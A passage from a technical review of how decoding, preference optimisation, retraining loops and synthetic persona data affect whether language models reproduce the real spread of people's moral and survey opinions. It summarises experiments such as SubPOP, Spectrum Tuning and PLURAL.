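Even if a model has learned the right shares, users may not see them in its output, which also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Decoding commonly uses a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the doctor shares stay at 50/30/20. At T = 0.6 they become about 61/26/13, and the collision ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, gives A every time.

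Nucleus sampling, another common method, keeps the most probable options until their combined share reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 75%, A and B are enough, so the method drops C and the shares become 62.5/37.5/0. In all of these cases, a test that used the developer's usual decoding settings would show a model that was too uniform, even if training had worked perfectly.

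These figures apply when the model answers with a single letter. In longer replies, decoding acts on each token, so the result also depends on phrasing. Suppose A replies begin in five different ways, each with a probability of 10%, while all B replies share one opening (30%) and all C replies share another (20%). Greedy decoding then always gives B, the middle view, because its opening is the most probable. At a temperature of 0.6, the shares are about 35% A, 43% B and 22% C. If compromise answers tend to use stock phrases, low-temperature decoding could create a blended stance that the model never learned. Researchers can check for this by sampling the same trained model at a temperature of 1.

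### What preference optimisation aims for

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, or reward, and assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% prefer the other, the difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. This small difference represents the disagreement accurately, but the next step, training to maximise the reward, distorts it.

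RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model m₀. As Dierking and colleagues set out, the ideal result is

m(y | x) ∝ m₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here β is the inverse temperature, so a higher β means a weaker penalty. Some papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal. DPO has the same optimum. The table shows how often a model at that optimum would give the answer that 55% of people prefer, depending on β and how often the starting model gave it.

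| Inverse temperature | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99% | 93% |

SFT on the same people's answers has its optimum at 55% whatever the starting model. Preference optimisation reaches 55% in only one of these nine cases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that preference optimisation matches people's preferences only when the inverse temperature is 1 and the starting model gives all answers equal probability. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but disappear.

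The second condition is unrealistic. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two starting models and found that one reply was often far more probable than the other. They suggest that length may be the reason, since every extra token makes a reply less probable. If the starting model gives a view zero probability, no reward can make the trained model express it.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem. Skobelev and colleagues divide the error of preference optimisation into a part due to imperfect fitting, which can shrink with more data, and a part due to the objective itself, which can remain even with unlimited data. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the model's limits matter too, using rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. A varied set of valid answers could score perfectly under such rewards. But if the model cannot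 represent the ideal distribution and the penalty is weak, training will tend towards a narrow set of safe answers, because even a small gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety.

A different objective can avoid this. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a reward for varied output and proved that the ideal model then matches the reward model's preferences exactly, which would be 55/45 here. The unmodified method made one small model produce unreadable text. A modified version kept the text readable and reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

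Dierking and colleagues instead have the developer choose a target share for each view and penalise the model for departing from it. A view with a positive target share then keeps a positive share however large β becomes. With a 55/45 target, a reward gap of 0.20 and a penalty of strength 1, the majority view would rise to 60% and stop there, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would approach 100%.

### How pooled preferences can produce a compromise

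With more than two answers, pooling the comparisons can change which answer wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when the data leave out something that affected people's choices, such as who they are. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

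On the doctor question, the Borda count can favour the middle view. Suppose the 50% who choose A like B second best, and so do the 20% who choose C. The 30% who choose B are evenly divided between A and C as their second choice. The comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 50% to 50% |
| A against C | 65% to 35% |
| B against C | 80% to 20% |

B's average is 0.65, A's is 0.575 and C's is 0.275. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives rewards of about 1.08 for B, 0.86 for A and 0 for C. At an inverse temperature of 10, a model that initially gave all three answers equally often would end up with a blended stance, answering B about 90% of the time and C almost never.

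Even a majority may not prevent this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If 52% ranked A first, 28% B and 20% C, with the same pattern of second choices, A would beat both alternatives head-to-head, but B would still have the higher Borda score, 0.64 to A's 0.59.

B may be a reasonable choice for a developer who wants one answer that few users will hate, since most people in this example find it acceptable. But that aim differs from distributional pluralism, and a developer who pools comparisons may not realise that the training method leads to B rather than A.

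Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The reward model learns to omit this information, even though it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. SFT has the same problem, since it counts a casual opinion and a deep conviction as one answer each.

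These problems come from pooling the personas' preferences. If the persona stays in the prompt, the reward model can learn separate rewards for the retired nurse and the man who cared for his dying mother. Preference optimisation would then push the model towards each persona's favourite answer. That may be what steerable pluralism needs if the persona has a definite view, but if the persona stands for a group whose members disagree, the same amplification will happen within the group.

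### The generator as the target

With synthetic personas, the target of SFT is the generator's distribution of answers, which may differ from the public's. For total variation, the distances add up in a simple way:

TV(model, people) ≤ TV(model, generator's answers) + TV(generator's answers, people)

More synthetic data can reduce the first term on the right but has no effect on the second. If the personas split 70/20/10, as in the earlier example, a perfectly trained model will have a collision ratio of 1 measured against the training data and 1.42 measured against people. Researchers could therefore correctly call the model calibrated if they used the first measure, or correctly report mode collapse if they used the second.

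Changing the mix of personas can help, but only within limits. The share of C in the mixture is a weighted average of how often each persona answers C, so it can't exceed the rate of the persona that answers C most often. If that persona defers to the family only 15% of the time, no weighting will produce the 20% found among people. The developer would have to change how the generator plays its personas, for instance by giving it real respondents' answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

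### Retraining a model on its own answers

The gap can grow if the trained model generates the training data for the next one. Suppose each model fits its training data perfectly and generates the next model's data at a temperature of 0.6. If the first model has learned a 50/30/20 split, the second learns 61/26/13, the third learns 76/18/6, and the fourth answers A 90% of the time.

Most of the theory of repeated retraining is about another source of narrowing, the choice of which answers to keep. Falahati and colleagues start from an earlier result that a model collapses onto the highest-scoring answers if every round favours answers that score well on one fixed reward. They ask what happens when two groups with different rewards share the selection. In each round the model writes several candidates, one group chooses among them (the first with probability s, the second with probability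 1 − s), and the model trains on the chosen answers.

Under the paper's assumptions, the model keeps both groups' preferred answers indefinitely. If each group strongly dislikes the other's favourites, the shares of the model's answers that match each group's favourites approach the groups' shares of the selections, s and 1 − s. If the dislike is weaker, the paper gives a range. For example, suppose the first group makes 60% of the selections and each group's reward for the other's favourites is effectively 2 points lower than for its own. If the share of answers matching the first group's favourites settles, it settles between 54% and 69%.

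The result rests on several assumptions:

- The number of candidates in each round is very large, and the model fits the selected answers exactly.
- Both groups' favourites have some probability at the start.
- The two sets of favourites do not overlap.
- No other answer gains ground from the combined selections.

The last condition excludes compromises like B. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that a compromise supported by both groups would need separate treatment. Their update rule shows what would happen in a simple case where two equally influential groups favour A and C, the model starts with equal shares of those two answers, and neither group ever accepts the other's favourite. Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 2·exp(−d), where d is how much less reward each group gives to B than to its own favourite. If d is below log 2, or about 0.69, B eventually replaces both A and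 C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that each group would choose its favourite over B less than two-thirds of the time. If the preferences are stronger than that, B disappears and A and C remain.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that the result is fragile. In a simple simulation, two preferences survived when their ideal outputs were far apart, but the model collapsed to a compromise when they were close. The team then retrained an image generator with two preferences that favoured different classes of picture. When the preferences had equal influence, the entropy of the classes stayed at 1.10. When one preference made only 30% of the selections, the entropy fell to 0.04, which means the smaller preference had almost vanished. A 70/30 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. A moral view like C, which only a fifth of people hold, could be lost in the same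 way.

Predictions also depend on how a theory represents disagreement. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) treats differences between people as random variation around one shared reward. On that assumption, someone who chooses a different answer is departing from a common standard rather than expressing a separate view, and retraining converges on whatever scores best overall. Without outside data, a small change in the rewards can also produce a very different model.

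*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lets people's preferences drift towards what the model shows them. If all the training data are synthetic, an answer with a large enough early lead can eliminate all the others. A large enough share of fixed reference data in each round prevents this and leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. The reference data also guarantee a minimum share for every view they contain. If half of each round's data came from real people who split 50/30/20 between A, B and C, C could not fall below 10%, although the other half might still distort the overall shares.

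This narrowing isn't inevitable in a single round of SFT on unfiltered persona answers, because that process involves no selection. It becomes relevant when developers reuse a trained model as the generator or filter the persona answers by one judge's idea of quality.

### Small samples, long answers and new questions

The derivation of the mixture uses the true shares of the answers, but a model trains on a finite sample. If a developer samples ten persona answers to the doctor question from a 50/30/20 mixture, there is an 11% chance that none of them is C, and the model with the lowest training loss would then never give C. With 100 answers, C will almost certainly appear, but its share will typically be off by about four percentage points. If each question appears only once, with one persona's answer, the lowest training loss comes from memorising that answer. The model will learn a mixture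 only if it generalises across similar questions, or if training stops before it memorises the answers. Skobelev and colleagues' experiments with real survey answers suggest that enough data can overcome this, but the theory gives no estimate of how much is enough.

Skobelev and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens for longer replies, because their limit on the collision error grows with the square root of the reply's length. If the KL divergence is 0.01 per token, the limit is 0.1 for a single token, 0.5 for 25 tokens and 1 for 100. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so at this divergence the guarantee is useless for replies of 100 tokens or more.

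The loss also becomes a poor guide to the model's views. On the doctor question, a model that answers B 98% of the time has a loss 2.2 higher than the ideal. Averaged over a 100-token reply, the difference is only 0.022 per token, and slightly better prediction of the personas' vocabulary could easily offset it. The average loss could then improve while a view was disappearing from the model's answers.

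The largest gap in the theory is that it does not cover questions absent from the training data, because the proof treats each question separately. After training on the doctor question, a model might answer a question about a friend's unfaithful partner with a realistic spread of views, or it might fall back on the stance it had before. The outcome depends on which questions the network has learned to treat as similar, and cross-entropy alone does not determine that.

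Removing the personas makes this harder because it removes the evidence of which opinions go together. The people who would tell the patient the truth may also be the ones who would tell the friend. If the training data consist of separate questions and answers without personas, a model can match the share of people who give each answer without learning that the answers to the two questions are connected. In a conversation that covers both questions, it could combine opinions that few real people hold together.

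## Fine-tuning experiments that use real people's answers

If a model trained on persona data gives answers that are too uniform, the generator may have written too narrow a range of answers, or the training may have lost variety. Training on real people's answers helps separate these explanations. Survey respondents disagree, so if a model trained on their answers still gives everyone the same one, the training lost the variety. These experiments show what fine-tuning does to disagreement in the data, but not whether a generator's personas resemble people.

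### How much data a model needs

Skobelev and colleagues used two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and answers from 22 countries in the World Values Survey. They sorted respondents into groups by period, place, age, sex, education and, in the American surveys, race. A training prompt might tell the model that it is a white woman in her thirties, living in the South in the 1990s, with a high-school diploma, then ask whether she favours the death penalty for murder and require a one-letter reply. The target is the letter that one real member of the group chose. This is training with the persona kept in the prompt, but each description fits many respondents who disagree, so the model has to learn a spread of answers for each description.

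The four models were instruction-tuned and had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and training adjusted less than 1% of them. Before training, three of the models gave answers that were too uniform on every survey, with median collision ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. At 2.92, a model has about a third as many effective answers as the people it imitates. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. The team trained each model on sets ranging from about ten answers to more than a million. Beyond roughly 3,000 answers, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1, and with all the data they were within about 2%.

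Training on too few persona answers could make a model narrower. Qwen3.5-2B, which had needed no correction, rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey early on before it recovered.

The General Social Survey test covered 18,270 combinations of question and group, so most of them can't have appeared in a training set of 3,000 answers. The models must have learned something general about how widely survey answers spread, rather than each group's views separately. That probably explains why the collision ratio became accurate with so little data, and it is a reason not to rely on that ratio alone. Total variation is better evidence that the models learned people's views. Its median fell from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 with all the data, and it kept falling as the training sets grew. Matching the share of people who give each answer seems to take far more data than matching the amount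 of variety.

Those distances are measured mostly against people whose answers were in the training data. The median distance was much larger, 0.19 to 0.28, for respondents whom the team had used for neither training nor validation. However, some of these comparisons use only five respondents. Five people drawn at random from a population that splits 50/30/20 will on average be about 0.25 away from it, so even a perfect model could score this badly. A bigger limitation is that every test question also appeared in training, with other people's answers.

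The same team also trained the models on programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Programs are much longer than one letter, so the theoretical limit on the collision error is of little use. The team measured how similar the programs were in structure. Both Qwen models began too varied, and training raised their collision ratios from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00. One Gemma model began too uniform, and its ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97. The other Gemma model stayed close to 1. So fine-tuning can make long outputs more or less varied as needed, at least for code. But moral views are not interchangeable in the way that two differently structured programs can be when they solve the same problem equally well.

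### New questions and new groups

Theory doesn't settle how a model will answer questions that were not in its training data. To find out, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP, described in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Its training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, it gives the share of people choosing each answer in 22 groups, such as Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000. Each prompt contains a group's name and a question. Training lowers the KL divergence between the group's answer shares and the model's probabilities for the same answers.

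The team fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. On the Pew questions, the models' answers were a Wasserstein distance of 0.138–0.173 from the groups' real answers with the best prompting method, and 0.094–0.106 after fine-tuning. On the General Social Survey, the distance fell from 0.160–0.206 to 0.096–0.121. These reductions of 32% to 42% are a little smaller than the maximum of 46% in the paper's abstract. A fresh sample of real respondents would have been only about 0.03 away, so fine-tuning closed at most about half of the gap between the models and people.

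Some of this gain could come from flattening the model's answer probabilities rather than from learning people's opinions. Models often put nearly all their probability on one option, so spreading it more evenly would bring them closer to a divided public. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Pew questions, which cut its average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions outside the training set. Flattening the original model's probabilities with a single well-chosen temperature cut the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

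Flattening can't explain all of the SubPOP results. On the Pew questions, a perfectly even split was 0.178 away from people's answers, and the fine-tuned models were much closer. Their predictions also depended on which group the prompt named. Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with a model's predictions when the prompt named that group or a different one. The fine-tuned model's error grew as the named group's education moved further from the real group's, just as real groups' answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning. The training data covered only two of the six education groups, so the model had inferred roughly where the other four belonged.

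This ability extended to other kinds of group. For 23 groups that were not in the training data, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 43% of the gap between the original model and a fresh sample of people, compared with 47% for the 22 groups that were in it. It did worst, closing 28% of the gap, on people who gave their race as "other", a label that gives very little information about who is in the group.

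The gains also varied by topic. The same model's distance from people fell by two-thirds on a survey about trust in science, but by only a quarter on one about guns. The training data included surveys about Covid and scientists, but none devoted to guns. Jo tested the effect of topic by sorting Pew questions into eight topics, training on one at a time and testing on the others. The model improved in nearly every pairing. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on Covid or politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology. If moral questions work the same way, training on the doctor question would help most with questions about honesty and family duty, and less with a question about eating meat, for example.

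When some people have already answered a question, a simpler alternative to fine-tuning is to report the share of them who gave each answer. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested whether fine-tuning is more accurate. They took 20 questions from each of five surveys, trained on samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and measured the distance from the full survey's results, on a different scale from SubPOP's. The samples' own shares were 0.135 away on average. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.121 with one 4-billion-parameter model but 0.139 with an 8-billion-parameter one, which is worse than using the sample shares without a model. Ordinary fine-tuning had mostly copied the sample, including its random errors.

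Huang and colleagues added a second stage of training to reduce this problem, using pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as living in a town or in the country. The method estimates how answers shift along the scale between the two groups, pools that shift over all similar pairs, and uses it to correct the model's prediction for the smaller group. Predictions for groups with few respondents can therefore use information from larger groups. The average distance fell to 0.106 and 0.113 for the two models, and the method needed 53% to 69% less survey data than the raw sample for the same accuracy.

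The mathematical justification for the second stage assumes that each attribute has the same effect regardless of a person's other attributes, which is often false. For example, living in a rural area may be associated with deference to family among older people but not among younger ones. The method still worked on real surveys, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank when the population changed. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the improvement was 21% for new questions in the same countries, 12% for the same questions in new countries, and 8% when both were new.

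### Exact shares or individual answers

SubPOP gives the model the exact share of people who chose each answer, whereas a persona pipeline produces individual answers. In theory, training on either leads to the same optimum, but individual answers are a noisier signal. Suh and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same survey data to Llama-2-7B. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers on the two sets of new questions.

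| Training target | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Only the group's most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on individual answers in the right proportions worked nearly as well as training on the exact share of people who gave each answer. Training only on the most common answer lost most of the benefit, even though the surveys and groups were the same.

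The copies in that experiment matched the survey shares as closely as rounding allows, while real samples also vary by chance. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested training on random samples in a different task. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a bell curve with a given mean. The soft-target version trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. The hard-target version used numbers drawn at random from the distribution, 32 for each prompt over the whole of training.

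Both versions reduced the models' error on new distributions by a median factor of two to four. The hard-target version used about ten times as many training steps, but with the same number of steps, the two versions' results were statistically indistinguishable. This is encouraging for persona data because it means a developer can train on individual answers without first estimating the share of people who give each one. However, the prompts in this experiment stated the target distribution, unlike a question about a doctor. Both experiments also gave the model dozens of answers to each prompt, which is more than many persona datasets provide.

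### Training on many kinds of variety

The survey experiments mostly teach a model one kind of task. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to teach a more general ability to match a distribution. (Taylor Sorensen also led the 2024 paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism.) Their training data come from a collection of more than 90 tasks in which several outputs can be right. Some tasks consist of one person's survey answers or preferences, while others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, or of random draws. The training works as follows:

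1. Pick a task and take its description and a set of examples. Each example has an output, such as an answer, and usually an input, such as the question.
2. Shuffle the examples, so that their order carries no information.
3. Join everything into one text, with the description first and then each input followed by its output. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy loss on the outputs only. If the description is missing, skip the first output too.
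5. Update the model and move on to another task, going through the data only once.

The model learns different things from different positions in the text. When it predicts the first output, it has only the description and the question, so the best prediction for the doctor question is the population's 50/30/20 split. After several answers in which a respondent put family first, the best prediction gives more weight to C. Training on the later outputs therefore teaches the model to adapt to a person from examples. Training on the data only once makes it harder for the model to memorise individual answers.

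Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. The trained models' average JS divergence from the target distributions was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the trained models did better in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in 1.

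The improvement over the base models is smaller for opinions than the average suggests. About half of the average improvement comes from a single dataset in which the model predicts random draws from an urn. The average divergence fell from 0.097 to 0.086 on a dataset of opinions from many countries, and only from 0.143 to 0.141 on another set of opinions, rated on a seven-point scale. Training also raised the total probability that the models put on valid answers from about half to more than 90%, a practical gain that these figures don't include. The trained models could thus spread their answers about as well as a base model while following the format nearly as reliably as an instruction-tuned one.

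The team then changed one part of the method at a time to see what mattered.

| Version | Average JS divergence |
|---|---|
| Full method, 38,800 training texts | 0.069 |
| Loss on the first output only | 0.067 |
| Loss on all the text, including descriptions and inputs | 0.075 |
| Loss on the last output only | 0.103 |
| Full method, starting from instruction-tuned models | 0.069 |
| Full method, 3,900 training texts | 0.086 |
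| Same format, 3,900 texts from tasks that test knowledge and skill | 0.111 |

Training on the first output alone matched distributions about as well as the full method. This version is close to ordinary SFT on a description, a question and one answer, which is also the form persona data takes. The long chains of examples seem to help mainly with adapting to examples. When the team gave the models three examples and no description, the full method produced 42 different valid outputs per 100 attempts, compared with 33 for the first-output version. Training on only the last output did much worse at matching distributions, probably because the model had little practice at answering from a description alone.

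The last two rows suggest that the content of the data matters. With the same format and number of texts, data from tasks that mostly have one right answer gave a divergence of 0.111, against 0.086 for varied data. The untouched base models had a divergence of 0.083, so the single-answer data gave a worse result than no training, as the theory would predict, and the varied data gave no improvement. Varied data improved on the base models only when there was ten times as much of it, so quantity mattered too.

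The method worked equally well on instruction-tuned models, bringing them from 0.228 to 0.069. Suh and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Its distance from people fell from 0.308 to 0.109 on the Pew questions, almost matching the fine-tuned base model, though the gap between the two was larger on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121). SFT on varied data can evidently reverse most of the narrowing caused by earlier post-training. One drawback is that the models Sorensen and colleagues trained from base models scored lower than instruction-tuned ones on general ability tests.

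### Answers outside the survey format

Percentages obtained from a model can be brought closer to survey results without changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used regression to adjust the percentages from 15 unmodified models. With between one and ten real examples, agreement with the surveys rose by 16.3% on average, though it fell for some groups. This may be enough for a pollster, but a user who asks one of those models about the doctor will get the same answer as before. Fine-tuning does change the model, so the question is whether the change affects ordinary replies.

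Jo provides the most direct evidence. Most of the other survey experiments named a group in every prompt, but Jo's prompts contained only the question and the options, as they would if a model were trained on persona data with the persona removed. The improvement on new questions therefore shows that the model's default behaviour became more distributional when it had to pick a letter. Jo then asked the model eight questions in ordinary language, 100 times each, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Its replies before and after the training were not discernibly different.

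Jo looked for general trends in the replies and did not count how often each view appeared, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. Jo also tested just one very small model, which had learned to produce only answer letters. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer too much from survey scores, since a model can learn to vary its multiple-choice answers and still write the same essay for every user.

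Training on letters also made the model less accurate and less certain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost every subject that Jo reports. The model had apparently learned to hedge between options even when only one was correct. Jo also trained a copy of the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to questions such as what people read besides books. That copy improved on MMLU, but it often stopped a joke before the punchline and cut off about a third of its short stories, most likely because the game-show answers had taught it to stop after a few words. A developer who trains on one-line persona answers could run into the same problem.

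Variety can carry over from one task to another, but unevenly. In the study by Baldelli and colleagues, models trained on random numbers also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Before training, one 27-billion-parameter model named one of the same four cities 74% of the time. This fell to 15% after training with soft targets and 24% with hard ones. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers overall, but both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model gave less varied ones. Arithmetic generally got worse. One model's open-ended replies became more varied but less useful, according to an automated score that rewards both qualities. These tests reward any wide spread of answers, so they don't show whether the added variety matches the way people divide over a moral question.

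Sorensen and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary conversation. They told one of their trained models that it was a helpful assistant, gave it 200 open-ended prompts and had people judge whether each reply was acceptable. It produced more distinct acceptable replies than either the base model or the instruction-tuned one on half of the prompts, but did no better than the base model on the other half, and it often failed to follow requests for a particular length. Like the test with random cities, this one counted different replies and did not measure whose views they expressed.

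No study in this group has sampled full replies to a contested question from a trained model and counted how often each view appears. The fine-tuned models are also small by current standards. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. Larger models might need fewer examples to learn a spread of answers, or their stance from earlier post-training might be harder to change. These experiments give little evidence about which is more likely.

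## Fine-tuning experiments that use synthetic persona data

When developers train on data from synthetic personas instead of survey respondents, both the data generator and the training can remove disagreement. Most experiments with persona data keep a description of the person or their values in the prompt and test whether the trained model follows it. The few that remove the description measure national averages or writing style, not how often each moral view appears.

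### How generators narrow the data

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strongly a persona's description determines its answers. They chose 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person, then compared the answers with the person's own.

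Real people who fit the same description disagree a lot, and the descriptions explained only 19% of the variance in their answers. The descriptions explained much more variance in the models' answers, equal to 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models mostly gave the answer typical of people who fit the description. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for those people, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

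Asking the same persona repeatedly adds little variety. Answers varied between runs only 12% as much as real people vary around the average for their profile. Ten answers from a retired nurse persona would therefore express nearly the same opinion, whereas ten real retired nurses would disagree with one another.

How much harm this does depends on whether the persona stays in the prompt. Suchecki and Florès also report that the descriptions explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's. Together, the two sets of figures imply that Gemini's answers varied about 89% as much as people's overall, and GPT-5-mini's about 64% as much. Gemini made up for most of the missing variety within profiles by exaggerating the differences between them. Its pooled answers to a single question could therefore look almost as varied as the public's if a developer removed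 the personas, but a model trained with the personas included would learn that a person's background determines their opinions far more often than it does.

The models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's. By one measure, people's answers to the 15 questions had nearly ten independent patterns, while the models' had about five. A simulated person who would tell the patient the truth is therefore probably too likely to hold all the other opinions that tend to go with that view.

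Generators also tend to make all their characters agree with conventional moral norms. *PersonaWeaver* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2026) studied characters for games and simulations. The researchers used three models and several methods, including adapting profiles from Persona Hub, and created 1,000 characters with each combination of model and method. Each character rated ten moral statements on a four-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement. Although the characters had varied jobs and backgrounds, those adapted from Persona Hub and those a model had invented directly overwhelmingly agreed with the statements. GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna still produced mostly positive judgements when told to include a broad range of moral perspectives.

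The answers became more varied once Qraitem and colleagues assigned each character one of eight written moral positions, ranging from compassionate to thoroughly selfish. They compared the methods only with one another, not with people, so some of the original agreement may have been realistic. Their remedy produces unrealistic proportions because it gives all eight positions equal weight. One position is to cheat and deceive whenever it is advantageous, and probably fewer than one person in eight lives by that rule.

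*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found a related pattern when models judged blame in moral dilemmas. Libertarian-left personas were more lenient and authoritarian-right ones were the harshest, but personas changed the degree of blame more than its direction. On the doctor question, personas like these might all say, some gently and some sternly, that the doctor should tell the patient. The training data would then contain many versions of A and almost no C.

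### Building persona answers from a survey

One remedy is to give the generator a real person's views. Agarwal and colleagues did this in PLURAL for 2,000 respondents to the Integrated Values Survey. They combined related survey questions into 59 groups, then kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.

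A generator then worked through each respondent's answers to each group of questions in two stages:

1. From the respondent's profile and answers, it wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with a short reply that the respondent would prefer and another that took a contrasting position.
2. A second prompt expanded each short reply into a full, persuasive one that kept the same position.

The researchers chose the generator at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to reduce the influence of any one model. This procedure would yield 410,000 triplets from 2,000 respondents, but the paper reports about 500,000.

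The generator's instructions were to take sides and avoid sounding neutral. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply argues firmly against it. Clear positions make it easier for a model to learn which values a respondent prefers, but they can erase differences in how strongly people hold their views. Someone who leans slightly against unofficial strikes and someone who strongly condemns them could end up with the same forceful reply. The data also contain few, if any, replies that set out several views, so a model has little chance to learn Overton pluralism from them.

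Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the generated data preserved differences between countries. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a respondent came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. The generated replies had lost some of the national differences but kept most.

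The check on differences within countries is less conclusive. The team calculated the distance between each pair of respondents from the same country, first in the survey and then in the generated data. They divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's average, so 1 is the average distance between respondents. On this scale, the two sets of distances matched closely, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.051. But if the generator had halved every difference between people, the result would have been the same. The check therefore shows that the generator preserved the relative pattern of differences within each country, but not how much disagreement survived.

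To check the quality of the data, the researchers also read 50 triplets and judged 49 faithful to the respondent's survey answers. They then compared about 150,000 pairs of scenarios written for similar respondents and found that only 3.3% were close in meaning, so the generator was not reusing a few templates. However, it made some cultural mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

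### Training a separate model for each country

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of the five countries, with 17,400 to 18,900 triplets apiece. Each training example left out the persona and contained only the request and the two replies, but 78% of the triplets they read still mentioned demographic details such as the person's age or home region. The developer selects a country's values by choosing a model, without adding an instruction to the prompt.

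The team tested the models on 900 dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as how far a society rewards individual performance. GPT-5 Mini scored each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the model's average on each dimension with the country's score in GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. The training data came from a different survey with different questions, so what the models learned carried over to new dilemmas.

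The models moved closer to the countries' scores on seven of the nine dimensions, but changed little on gender equality and got worse on humane orientation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may have made it harder to teach less egalitarian answers about gender. The gains were smaller with other models. The Brazilian data reduced the error of two Qwen models by only 6% to 7%, although the team had not adjusted the training settings for them.

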